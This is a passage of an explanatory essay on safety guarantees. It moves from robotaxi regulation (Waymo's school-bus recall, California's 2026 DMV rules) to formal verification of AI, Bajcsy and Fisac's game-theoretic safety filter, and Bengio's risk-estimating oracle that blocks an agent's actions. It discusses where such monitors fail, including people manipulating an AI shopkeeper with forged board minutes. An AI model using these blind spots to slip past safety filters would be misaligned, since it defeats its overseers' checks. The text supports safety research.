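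The update didn't end the violations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) mentions five more in Austin that November. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

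Before California changed its rules, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When Cruise's cars kept blocking streets in 2023, the DMV had to negotiate with the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. It can now order a smaller fleet, a smaller area, shorter hours or a test driver in the car. Since July 2026, police officers who see a robotaxi break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the company 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer saw a risk of injury. A company that misses the deadline may lose its permit.

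Some of the new duties affect the worked examples directly. Companies testing cars on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more must report any braking harder than 5 m/s² that lasts at least half a second and cuts the speed by at least 3 m/s. The cut-in proof relies on braking at 7 m/s², so a company would have to report every emergency stop the proof requires. This gives it a reason to brake more gently, although harder braking is still allowed. If the car behind brakes at 5 m/s² and the one in front at 7, the gap needed at 14 m/s grows from 8.4 to 14 metres.

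Companies must also report each car that stops in a traffic lane and can't continue without a human driver. In 2023 activists immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Under the new rules, doing this would add an entry to the company's DMV record, even though the car stayed safely still.

An engineer could have written down part of the worst-case set for regulators. Limits on fleet size and hours reduce the company's business, but the old safety proof still holds under them. But the DMV's list is explicitly incomplete, and nobody can list every rule that legislators might pass. SFist reports that an Arizona proposal to make companies report near misses failed, while officials in Los Angeles are backing penalties for robotaxis that block traffic. No controller satisfies every rule that a regulator could adopt, since even a car that never moves would break a rule against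 blocking the road.

### What guaranteed safe AI asks of a world model

The price floor, the trading limits and the bus interlock each prevent one kind of failure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) seeks guarantees for much broader properties of advanced AI systems. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. These correspond to the dynamics, the bad set and the reachability tool in a closed-loop proof.

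The world model is the hardest part to get right. The $200 guarantee needs almost no model of customers, because the loss depends only on what the checkout and ordering programs do. But a guarantee that an AI system's medical advice never seriously injures anyone needs a model of how people respond to the advice, including after they come to trust it.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect the world model to be exact. It can contain probabilities, as well as sets of possibilities whose probabilities are unknown. The guarantee can likewise be a limit on the probability of harm. The world models they describe range from machine-learned ones that nobody can read to ones that people can inspect or that follow from the laws of physics. People can check an inspectable model for missing behaviour before they rely on the proof.

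Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, put people into such a model as players in a game. They argue that nobody can judge an AI system's output on its own, because its consequences depend on how people respond over time. Let z be the state of the whole interaction, including the conversation so far and the person's situation, let u be the system's next output and let w be the person's next action. With d(z) for the distance from harm, the value of the game is roughly

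V(z) = min{ d(z), max_u min_{w∈W(z)} V(z′) },

where z′ is the next state. This is the Hamilton–Jacobi game in discrete steps, with words in place of steering commands. A safety filter lets an output through if V stays positive whatever the person does next within W(z), and otherwise replaces it with a safer output.

The filter depends on the choice of W(z). If it contains everything a person could physically do, almost any useful output could lead to harm, since someone could misuse a recipe or a bus timetable. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore suggest leaving out clearly unrealistic behaviour. As with the smaller sets in the driving examples, the guarantee then holds only while people behave as the engineer assumed.

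### Can anyone model people well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs can't give strong guarantees against most of the dangers people fear from AI. Such guarantees need an accurate model of the system and measurements of its starting conditions. Engineers have both for a bridge, but Dickson sees no prospect of modeling a human body, let alone a society, in enough detail to prove that a given action will do no harm, and better theorem provers wouldn't supply that model.

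Social models are also open to the Lucas critique, and Project Vend is a small example. A model of its customers built after the first phase would have included haggling, but probably not forged board minutes.

One reply is that the engineer didn't have to foresee the minutes, because a model in which customers may send any text or file already includes them. Such a model can leave out people's psychology as long as it is accurate about what the system itself can do. This reply works well when the harm has to pass through something the system controls, such as a payment or a valve. It is much weaker for advice or persuasion, because the harm happens through a person's later actions, which no checkout program can block.

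Another reply is to choose narrowly bounded tasks. Dalrymple's research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency, set out to apply the approach to areas such as electricity grids, where engineers already have good models of the equipment. Even there, customers and suppliers respond to prices, so part of the model still has to describe how people behave.

Later work tries to avoid relying on one trusted model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a 2024 preprint by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, considers a program that weighs many theories of the world according to the evidence. The program looks for a theory that is still plausible and predicts a high risk, rather than averaging the predictions. Suppose one theory of a shop's customers has a 95 percent probability and puts the chance of a large loss from some decision at 0.1 percent. Another, in which customers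 forge documents, has a 5 percent probability and puts the chance at 20 percent. The average risk is 1.1 percent, so a filter that blocks any average risk above 5 percent would allow the decision. A more cautious filter with the same limit would block it if it counted the second theory as plausible and used that theory's estimate.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) builds on this idea. It proposes a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own, and suggests using it to block an AI agent's actions when the estimated risk is too high. Unlike a fixed world model, such a filter can revise its theories as people change.

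The mathematical bounds behind it still hold only if the program considers the true theory, or one close enough to it. A program whose theories all treat customers as either honest or stingy will give no weight to forgery until the first forged document arrives, and possibly not even then. It would underestimate the risk just when customers have found something new. A fixed cap on spending would still limit the loss.
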